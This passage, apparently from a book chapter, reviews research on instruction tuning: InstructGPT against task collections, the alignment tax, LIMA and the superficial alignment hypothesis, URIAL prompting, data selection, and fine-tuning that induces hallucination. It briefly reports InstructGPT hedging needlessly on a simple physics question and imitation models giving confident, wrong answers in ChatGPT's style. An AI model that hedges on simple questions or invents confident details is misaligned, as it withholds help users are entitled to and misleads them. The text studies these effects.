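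Lack of data does not explain the weaker results of the models tuned on task collections. OpenAI trained a model on about a million examples from each collection and kept the checkpoint that its reward model scored highest. In both cases, that checkpoint had been trained on 896,000 examples, 70 times the number of demonstrations used for the SFT model. The FLAN model's score had stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

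### Why the task collections fell short

Contractors sorted the customers' prompts by what they asked for.

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, emails and other new text) | 45.6% |
| Questions with no source text | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
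| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Academic datasets concentrate on tasks that are easy to score automatically, mainly classification and question answering. These tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while generation and brainstorming made up 57%. A program can check whether a model labelled a review correctly, but it can't easily judge a short story. Ouyang and colleagues add that public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

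The range of requests probably explains more of the difference than the length of the answers, since OpenAI's demonstrations were short too. Answers to prompts written by contractors, which made up most of the SFT data, averaged 38 tokens, and half were 18 tokens or fewer. Answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 31 tokens for answers in FLAN V2, an enlarged version of FLAN.

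Even in FLAN's own academic tests, the benefit of instruction tuning also varied by task. It helped on only three of seven tasks in which the model had to finish a sentence or resolve a pronoun, apparently because a text predictor can already do these without instructions.

### What each stage contributed

SFT accounts for a large part of InstructGPT's lead over the task collections. On the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of zero means that raters are evenly split, the SFT model is 0.86 ahead of the FLAN model and InstructGPT is 1.02 ahead of the SFT model. So changing the demonstrations helped nearly as much as adding preference fine-tuning. This comparison is rough because the scale doesn't fit perfectly. The two gaps together predict that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it actually did so 78% of the time.

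SFT also beat the prepared prompt, and it needed very little computing. A developer with a few thousand well-chosen demonstrations could therefore have had a much better assistant than GPT-3 without collecting any comparisons. (The SFT model did get a little help from them, because OpenAI used the reward model to decide which version of it to keep.)

Preference fine-tuning then produced outputs that raters preferred to the SFT model's nearly three-quarters of the time. This fits Lambert's account, in which SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions, and preference fine-tuning adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

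The best-known result comes from both training stages combined. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. GPT-3 contained far more knowledge but was much worse at doing what users asked.

The tuned models also followed instructions that were rare in their training data, at least 96% of which was in English. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the behavior, and they note that InstructGPT often answers in English when the instruction is in another language.

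On tasks that should use only the text supplied, such as summarization, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But preference fine-tuning may also have taught it a bad habit. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began by explaining that nobody could predict this accurately, and listed the size and density of the ball among the unknowns. The instructions had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. (They found smaller gains in toxicity than in helpfulness, and none in bias.)

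### The alignment tax

Preference fine-tuning made GPT-3 worse at some of the academic tasks it had been good at. When training a model to behave better reduces its abilities, researchers call the loss an alignment tax. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' scores out of 100 when the prompt included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
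| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that require arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Part of the loss came from SFT, which lowered three of the four scores. It lowered the HellaSwag score slightly more than RLHF did. On the other three tests, most of the loss came from RLHF.

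OpenAI's remedy was to keep some pretraining going. During reinforcement learning, the model also practised ordinary next-token prediction on text from GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight passages for every response that the reward model scored. This adds one term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

OpenAI set $\gamma$, the weight on the old text, to 27.8. It called the model in the last column InstructGPT, and raters liked that model's outputs about as much as those of the version without the extra term. Adding the old text roughly doubled the training time.

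A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute for training on pretraining text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, didn't restore the benchmark scores and sharply reduced the reward. The penalty probably failed because it applies only to the model's responses to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining text covers everything else the model has learned.

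Adding pretraining text only partly solved the problem. Without worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3, and it still trailed GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and translation. The pretraining text can also bring back behaviors the developer wanted to remove, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering it for toxic content.

### What the comparison can't settle

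Most of the people who judged the models had also produced the demonstrations and rankings used to train them. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by hiring a second group, who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. A reward model trained on rankings from four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% it achieved for the contractors in its training data.

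So InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of 40 people, but the second group came through the same hiring companies as the first. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups. Nearly all the prompts were in English, and most of the customers who wrote them came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts.

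Some of the 73% win rate over the SFT model may also come from practice on realistic requests, in addition to the switch from demonstrations to comparisons. Customers wrote 11% of the prompts for SFT, 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning, and the test prompts came from customers too. Training another model on demonstrations for the same customer prompts would have separated the two effects, but it would have required paying contractors to write some 30,000 more answers.

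FLAN and T0 were at a disadvantage because they were designed to improve performance on unfamiliar academic tasks, and OpenAI did not select the examples closest to its customers' requests. The result is strong evidence against training an assistant only on these collections as they are. It is much weaker evidence against existing data in general, which also includes forum answers and how-to articles.

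### Mixing tasks with conversation

Ouyang and colleagues thought the best model for following instructions would learn from both kinds of data. The public collections kept growing, and *The Flan Collection* (2023) merged most of them into a set of 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples. According to *SMART* (2024), which selects training data from that set, it also includes a few dialogue datasets. Other developers made their own blends. *InstructRetro* (2023), for example, combines FLAN with social dialogue, long answers to questions and conversations written by volunteers. Its blend has 128,000 examples, all converted to one chat format.

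Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter base model, Meta's LLaMA, separately on each of twelve datasets and on two mixtures. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 805 open-ended requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The table also includes scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Training data | Win rate on open-ended requests | MMLU | Average of six tests |
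|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | 3.2% | 50.6 | 29.8 |
| Open Assistant (conversations written by people) | 58.1% | 43.3 | 36.9 |
| ShareGPT (users' chats with existing models) | 70.5% | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| Mixture of four human-written datasets | 35.0% | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| The same mixture plus three model-written datasets | 56.5% | 49.3 | 45.2 |

FLAN V2 gave the best knowledge score of the twelve datasets and the lowest win rate on open-ended requests, repeating the contrast OpenAI found, with a different base model and a different judge. Mixing datasets raised the average over all six tests, but the human-written mixture did worse in conversation than Open Assistant alone. Open Assistant won 58.1% of the time, while the mixture, which took only about 14% of its examples from Open Assistant, won 35%.

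GPT-4's judgments probably exaggerate the gap. Across the models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers, and models tuned on FLAN give short answers. GPT-4 also rated a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger mixture above a 65-billion-parameter one trained on the human-written mixture, but people found the bigger model's answers acceptable more often. InstructGPT's evaluation doesn't have this weakness because people judged the answers.

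Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites a similar result from the experiments behind QLoRA, a memory-saving fine-tuning method. Models trained on 9,000 conversation samples did better on chatbot tests than models trained on 450,000 samples of public instruction data.

A small mixture can work well. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 open-ended questions with long answers, and others on tens of thousands of shorter, more test-like examples. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the models trained on the small set, while the other models did better on standard benchmarks. Models trained on the 1,000 open-ended examples plus 1,000 of the test-like ones did well on both measures.

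The order of training may also matter. *Infinity Instruct* (2025) reports that task data alone didn't produce the best conversation, but that it helped when conversational data followed in a second stage. In *CLASS-IT* (2025), very small models did better when trained on one dataset after another than on a mixture, though the most promising order was conversation first, then question answering. The datasets differed in size, so this is weak evidence about which should come first.

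Wei and colleagues found that FLAN generally improved as they added task clusters, but Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, point out that such a trend shows only that added tasks help on average. In 751 fine-tuning runs, they varied the mix of task types while keeping the number of examples at 6,000. With a 32-billion-parameter model, training on all seven other types raised accuracy on multi-step questions only from 20% to 22%. Dropping three of the seven, including critiques of research methods, raised it to 34%. All the tasks in that test came from one collection of neuroscience papers, so the effects of particular combinations may not carry over to an assistant.

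## Human votes on models tuned with about a thousand examples

OpenAI used nearly 13,000 demonstrations for the first stage of InstructGPT and then added comparisons. A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), mostly Meta researchers, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations and no comparisons. Crowd workers often found the tuned model's answers as good as those of commercial products, or better. The paper and the model are both called *LIMA*, short for "less is more for alignment".

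### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The experiment tested what Zhou and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, meaning any training after pretraining, then "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If the hypothesis is right, a base model can already write good advice about the neighbour's music, and fine-tuning only makes that kind of text the default.

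A format is much simpler than a body of knowledge, so a small dataset should be enough to show the model which format to use. Fine-tuning would need far more examples if it had to teach tenancy law or how to calm an angry person.

But the reverse inference is weaker. If a model trained on 1,000 examples wins many votes, that could be because fine-tuning teaches only format, or because raters mostly notice format and miss other differences.

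The hypothesis is also vaguely worded. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain that nobody has defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so supporters and critics can argue about different claims. They treat anything that adapts a pretrained model to a task, whether a prompt, a set of examples or a change to the weights, as a program with a length in bits. Their version of the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once the pretrained model is available. In their benchmark experiments, programs of a few kilobytes often improved performance substantially. This version is testable, but it no longer mentions style. A few kilobytes could hold a page layout or a method for solving equations, so evidence for the new claim isn't evidence that fine-tuning teaches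 only format.

### Choosing the examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that varied as much as possible and responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took three quarters of the examples from public websites.

| Source | Examples | Average response in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
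| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an academic task collection | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The thousand examples contain about 750,000 tokens, nearly as much text as *War and Peace*. About half of the response text comes from wikiHow, and because the SFT loss counts every token, the model was trained largely on long, orderly how-to articles.

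A program could pick the Stack Exchange examples. It sampled across the site's many communities so that programming wouldn't crowd out subjects such as cooking and travel, and looked for high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone. It took the top answer to each question if that answer scored at least 10. It dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, and answers that referred to other answers. It also dropped answers in the first person, such as one beginning "I had a neighbour like that", because an assistant has no such experiences. It stripped out links and images but kept lists and blocks of code.

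The researchers sampled a wikiHow category, then an article from it, and used the article's title as the prompt. Moderators keep the quality of both sites high, so the examples needed little checking.

Good examples were harder to find on Reddit, where users vote for what amuses them and a sarcastic comment often beats an informative one. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose 150 stories and poems by hand from the most upvoted posts on r/WritingPrompts, where posts are meant to entertain. They took only questions from r/AskReddit, for use in testing, because they didn't trust the top answers.

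The researchers wrote the last 200 responses themselves, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. They also edited the 50 academic examples to match this style. Thirteen of the prompts were harmful requests, which the researchers partly or wholly refused. They admit the work took significant mental effort and would be hard to scale up. If each answer took an hour, 200 answers would take one person five working weeks.

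LIMA was trained without a reward model, but its training still relied on human preferences. Stack Exchange users had voted on answers for free, and the researchers added their own judgements by filtering and hand-picking examples. As training continued, the model got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT graded the model's own answers higher. Because the loss did not indicate answer quality, the researchers chose the final version by hand, using 50 further prompts.

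### Counting the votes

For each of 300 prompts, crowd workers saw one response from LIMA and one from another model, and marked which was better or that neither was significantly better. The results for four of the other models were as follows.

| Opponent, April 2023 | LIMA equal or preferred | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
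| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |

The middle column counts every tie in LIMA's favour. GPT-4's responses won outright 57% of the time, and GPT-4 would score higher if ties were counted in its favour instead. LIMA's 58% against Bard also includes ties, so it doesn't show that raters preferred LIMA. Zhou and colleagues list Bard with Claude and GPT-4 among the models that people typically preferred to LIMA. With one vote per prompt, each percentage has a margin of error of five or six points.

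Raters tended to prefer LIMA's answers to DaVinci003's, even though OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with RLHF. But the two models had different base models, so the result could mean either that 1,000 good examples improve a model more than RLHF does, or that LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B, was a better one to start from. The experiment didn't include a version of LLaMA 65B trained with RLHF, which would have separated the two explanations. InstructGPT's evaluation compared fine-tuning on written examples with RLHF on the same base model, and RLHF did better.

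The prompts were also a narrow test. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts, both drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. The second group supplied 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the other 70 came from r/AskReddit. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the groups had significant contact beforehand and that the data show some shared assumptions. Of the 50 prompts for which they examined LIMA's responses, 43 had a training example in a related format.

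They judged half of those 50 responses excellent and said that six failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, four responses failed. The samples are small, but they suggest that the model could handle unfamiliar requests reasonably well. Inconsistency was a bigger worry, as Zhou and colleagues warn that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that an unlucky random draw or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response.

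### Fifty times as much data from a machine

The fifth opponent, a 65-billion-parameter copy of Alpaca, did share LIMA's base model. A Stanford group had released the original, smaller Alpaca two months earlier. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 instructions with answers that people had written. They used samples of these to prompt text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model whose answers LIMA's raters also saw, to write 52,000 more pairs for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than $100.

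Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher model, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised them, and they acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also found that Alpaca's answers contained made-up information even more often than text-davinci-003's. One answer gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974.

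LIMA's crowd workers generally preferred its answers to those of the larger Alpaca, and by a wider margin than they preferred them to DaVinci003's. The near-perfect tie between Alpaca and its teacher, DaVinci003, therefore doesn't seem to have held with different prompts and judges, even though the larger Alpaca's base model was nine times the size of the original's.

The comparison with Alpaca is the cleanest of LIMA's five, and it shows that tuning on 1,000 examples can beat tuning on 52,000. It doesn't show that using fewer examples helped, because the data also came from different sources. Alpaca's came from a single model that tended to answer briefly and that OpenAI had already trained on human feedback, while LIMA's came from people who had written at length and whose writing other people had voted for.

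### What raters reward

Some of LIMA's lead over Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the two models that did worst against it, probably comes from giving longer answers. LIMA's training responses averaged nearly 700 tokens, whereas Taori and colleagues say that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust for this, so it is unclear how much of the lead length explains. Length was also a suspected factor in OpenAI's experiment on Reddit summaries.

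*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) turned this suspicion into a training method by keeping only the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca's data. For a test prompt that asked for an inspiring speech by a pirate captain, the published comments praise the resulting model for detail and vividness. They criticize a model trained on 1,000 examples chosen for quality for giving a shorter, less detailed speech. Preferring the longer, more detailed answer may be fair for a speech, but it would be a bad rule for a simple factual question, such as what time zone Lisbon is in.

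Selecting the longest examples also worked on OpenHermes, a much larger collection. After training on 1,000 of them, Mistral 7B scored 6.97 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 usually grades. Training on about a million examples raised the score only to 7.22.

A single vote also doesn't show what the rater liked about an answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, suggest that tests like LIMA's may favour longer and more polite answers. They had GPT-4 grade helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement separately, and ChatGPT grade safety. Two models built on Llama 2 7B had nearly equal average scores, 4.46 and 4.47 out of 5. Vicuna, trained only with SFT, scored higher for helpfulness (4.43 against 4.10). Meta's chat model, trained with RLHF, was more engaging and safer, and wrote a third more words. Which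 model would win a vote depends on which of these qualities the rater cares about.

Raters in LIMA's study agreed with one another 82% of the time, counting half a point when only one of the two marked a tie. That rules out carelessness, but the raters could still all share a particular taste. GPT-4 agreed with them nearly as often, so it seems to share any such taste.

### Changing the data

Zhou and colleagues also tested which features of their data mattered. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets, usually of 2,000 examples each, and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6.

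Training on Stack Exchange worked better than training on wikiHow. The researchers attribute this to Stack Exchange's more varied prompts, since every wikiHow prompt is a how-to question, but they note that the sites differ in other ways too. Models trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than those trained on unfiltered ones. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no difference.

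The half-point difference is hard to interpret because the grading scale favours the kind of answer the filters kept. An answer needed headings, bullet points or numbered lists to earn a 6. An insightful but badly organised answer got a 5, and a clear, complete answer that lacked detail could get a 3. The filters had removed every answer under 1,200 characters, so a model trained on the rest would write longer answers and score better on this scale, whether or not its advice had improved.

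The result on quantity is easier to believe, but it comes only from adding more examples of one kind from one website. It fits OpenAI's experience with FLAN, where scores stopped rising less than halfway through the data.

The most persuasive evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversations. Each of the 1,000 examples was a single question and answer. The model could still refer back to earlier turns in ten test conversations, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers then added 30 conversations, ten they wrote and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the model again from the start. It then failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples can't teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so it must already have had the ability. Length is unlikely to explain the drop in outright failures.

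LIMA also did poorly at first on requests for a specific layout, such as a marketing plan with five named parts. Training it on six examples with unusual formats, none of them a marketing plan, was enough for it to write a plan for a coffee shop under the right headings.

### Three examples and no training

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a prompt might be able to select it instead. Lin and colleagues first measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts and, for each token in an answer, gave the base model the same preceding text. The tuned model's next token was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals.

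These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning. The base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun, and the biggest differences came in the first few words. On its own, the base model might have opened with an insult and continued in the same way. A single token can also make an answer wrong. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025), the tuned model correctly adds up a bakery bill to $694, while the digit the base model rated most likely would have made it $894.

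Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a prompt of about 670 words that describes a good assistant and includes its answers to three questions. It works like the fourteen invented conversations that Askell and colleagues had used two years earlier, but pays more attention to style. The sample answers open warmly, list numbered points and end with a summary. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for its developer's SFT version. The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with the prompt, compared with 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF. Llama 2 7B with the prompt scored slightly lower than its tuned version.

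Much of this depended on presentation. When the same small Llama was given plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, it scored 3.32 for helpfulness and 3.56 for factuality. URIAL raised these scores to 4.22 and 4.16 and more than doubled the length of the answers. The fuller format may have led the model to include facts it would otherwise have omitted, or GPT-4 may have rated polished answers as more accurate than they were.

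In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with more models. The table gives the scores out of 10 for the first and second turns of the conversations.

| Model | Base model with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49, then 5.86 | 7.31, then 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61, then 6.61 | 7.37, then 7.03 |
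| Llama 3 70B | 7.71, then 5.09 | 8.96, then 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96, then 5.04 | 8.96, then 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions on the first turn only with Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. It lost clearly with the newer or stronger models, and every tuned version beat it on the second turn. URIAL's prompt has no examples of follow-up questions, which LIMA had supplied with 30 conversations. Adding a second turn to the prompt's three examples raised a smaller Llama's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44.

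URIAL's examples explain only part of its success. Zhao and colleagues found that one Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL, as long as it always chose the most likely token and was penalized for repeating itself. They also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, using from 3 to 4,000. With good examples, the two methods were about equal on the first turn, and fine-tuning was clearly better on the second.

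### Picking good examples by machine

LIMA's researchers chose their data partly by hand, which few developers can do for every new model. Much later work has tried to automate this. In *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call LIMA the founding motivation for this research and list methods that match or beat training on a full dataset with as little as 5% of it. One of them, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares how well a model predicts an answer with and without the instruction, and keeps the examples in which the instruction helps least.

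Results like these have often failed to carry over to other data. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested popular selection methods on several datasets and found that they often didn't consistently beat random selection. Selecting the data could also cost more than training on all of it. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports much the same for two datasets of a million or more examples, and also found that variety mattered more than quality. Length was again the best simple measure of quality.

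Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested selection methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples, because developers of real assistants train on hundreds of thousands or millions. Most methods did worse than random selection at that scale too. The exception, RDS+, selects training examples whose internal representations in the model are similar to those of a few sample questions of the kind it will face. A model trained on 326,000 examples chosen this way, about 6% of the pool, matched the average score of one trained on the whole pool.

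Their results also show that a judge's preferences can be misleading. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests, IFD's selection scored 57.4 and a balanced random selection of the same size scored 43.2. Averaged over all seven tests, however, IFD's selection scored 35.7 and the random selection 47.5, so a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have picked the dataset with the lower average.

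Work from 2026 hasn't settled the matter. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) finds that a well-chosen 10% beats the full data in nearly every evaluation, which it takes as a sign of redundancy and noise in the originals. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, object that "quality" is rarely clearly defined. They sorted two large task collections by four simple measures and trained separate models on the low, middle and high thirds. The most reliable measure was the length of the response relative to the prompt. LIMA's wikiHow examples, with prompts of 12 tokens and responses of 1,811, are an extreme case. But the judge's scores for the different thirds mostly overlapped. The task collections also contain many one-word answers, which give a model very little to learn from, so the finding may reflect the harm of very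 short answers more than the benefit of very long ones.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, find that an example's difficulty matters less than whether the selection covers the range of the original data. They sorted 50,000 examples from Tülu 3 into small groups of similar items and took one from each. With 2,500 examples chosen this way, a 7-billion-parameter model did as well on multiple-choice questions and a set of reasoning problems as it did with all 50,000. But on programming, it scored 31.8 with the 2,500 examples, 40.2 with five times as many, and 45.9 with the full set.

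## Tests of knowledge and skill after fine-tuning

The crowd workers who liked LIMA's answers judged them by reading them, whereas a benchmark measures how many questions with known answers a model gets right. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley tested the same fine-tuned models both ways, and the results conflicted.

### Answers that sound like ChatGPT's

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models to imitate ChatGPT. Users had posted enough of its answers online for the researchers to collect training data without using OpenAI's service. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a published dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

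About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were also impressed at first, but they thought less of the copies after running Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions such as when the first Harry Potter film came out.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
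|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Training on general conversations moved both models further from it.

Some of that drop may come from the scoring. The test requires an exact match, so a chatty sentence that contains the right year can count as wrong, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with benchmark formats. Format could also explain part of the gains in the last row, since those 6,000 answers were only a few words long. But the conversations didn't raise scores on any benchmark the researchers tried, including tests of programming and general knowledge, and adding more conversations didn't help.

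The models had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA wrote a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. When the researchers asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, the best copy wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. A crowd worker who had never studied reinforcement learning could not have noticed the error. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the workers'.

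This means that a model can nearly tie with a stronger one in a vote and still know much less. It doesn't show that LIMA's answers were false, because LIMA learned from different data. Switching to a larger base model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores, so Gudibande and colleagues advised open-source developers to work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

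### Why true demonstrations might teach guessing

The person who writes a demonstration usually knows things that the model doesn't. Leo Gao warned about this in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). In 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the language researcher Yoav Goldberg made it a central argument for reinforcement learning.

Suppose the writer of a demonstration about the neighbour's music looks up and mentions a real local rule against amplified music after eleven at night. If the rule never appeared in the model's pretraining data, the model has no basis for choosing eleven over ten or midnight. SFT still makes it more likely to state a specific hour. After thousands of such examples, the model may confidently supply a detail whenever a question seems to call for one, even if it doesn't have the information.

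The writer can't fix this by adding "I don't know" to some demonstrations. If the model has already learned the rule, such a demonstration trains it not to state the rule. The right response depends on what that particular model has learned, which the writer can't inspect.

The Decoder reports that Schulman describes one kind of false answer as "pattern completion behavior", in which the model fails to express its own uncertainty. Reinforcement learning could avoid the problem because it scores answers that the model produces itself. Invented answers score lower than ones the model knows, so training can teach the model to admit ignorance when it is internally uncertain. Goldberg (2023) concluded that models like ChatGPT require reinforcement learning.

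### Testing the argument with facts the model lacks

To test this, researchers first have to find out what a model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each factual question in ten prompts and collected 17 answers to each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. For example, the model placed a town called Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never in Hubbard County, the expected answer.

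They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fitted the results well:

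$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes on test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly.

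Errors also increased, though less steeply, on types of questions that were not in the training data. For example, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places made it worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without knowledge.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same decline in three open models but offer another explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names such as Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. At a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. If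 the damage came from a habit of guessing, both sets should have caused about the same amount, because both teach the model to answer with facts it didn't know.

The harm seems to occur because the network represents Bergadena much as it represents real cities, so training it to connect Bergadena with Greece also makes it associate Milan slightly more with Greece. When the researchers replaced one piece of each realistic name with a piece of code, the damage from 10,000 facts fell from 10.3 points to 7.2. Replacing two pieces reduced it to 3.8, and using pure codes reduced it to 2.1. The damage was greater the more closely the base model's representations of the names resembled those of real cities.

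This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Schulman and Goldberg. Kaplan and colleagues count errors only on questions that the model used to answer correctly, while the guessing argument is mainly about questions it could never answer. An untuned model and one that has learned to guess both get those questions wrong, so they score the same on them in a test that gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

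Forgetting can be reduced. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and kept a copy. They then trained the model on both known and new facts, penalising it for moving away from the copy's predictions, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. With this penalty, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

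The problem was also milder on ordinary instruction data. A small Qwen model answered 82.0% of a set of factual questions correctly before SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples and 79.5% afterward. With the penalty, it reached 85.2%, and its open-ended answers received slightly higher ratings.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

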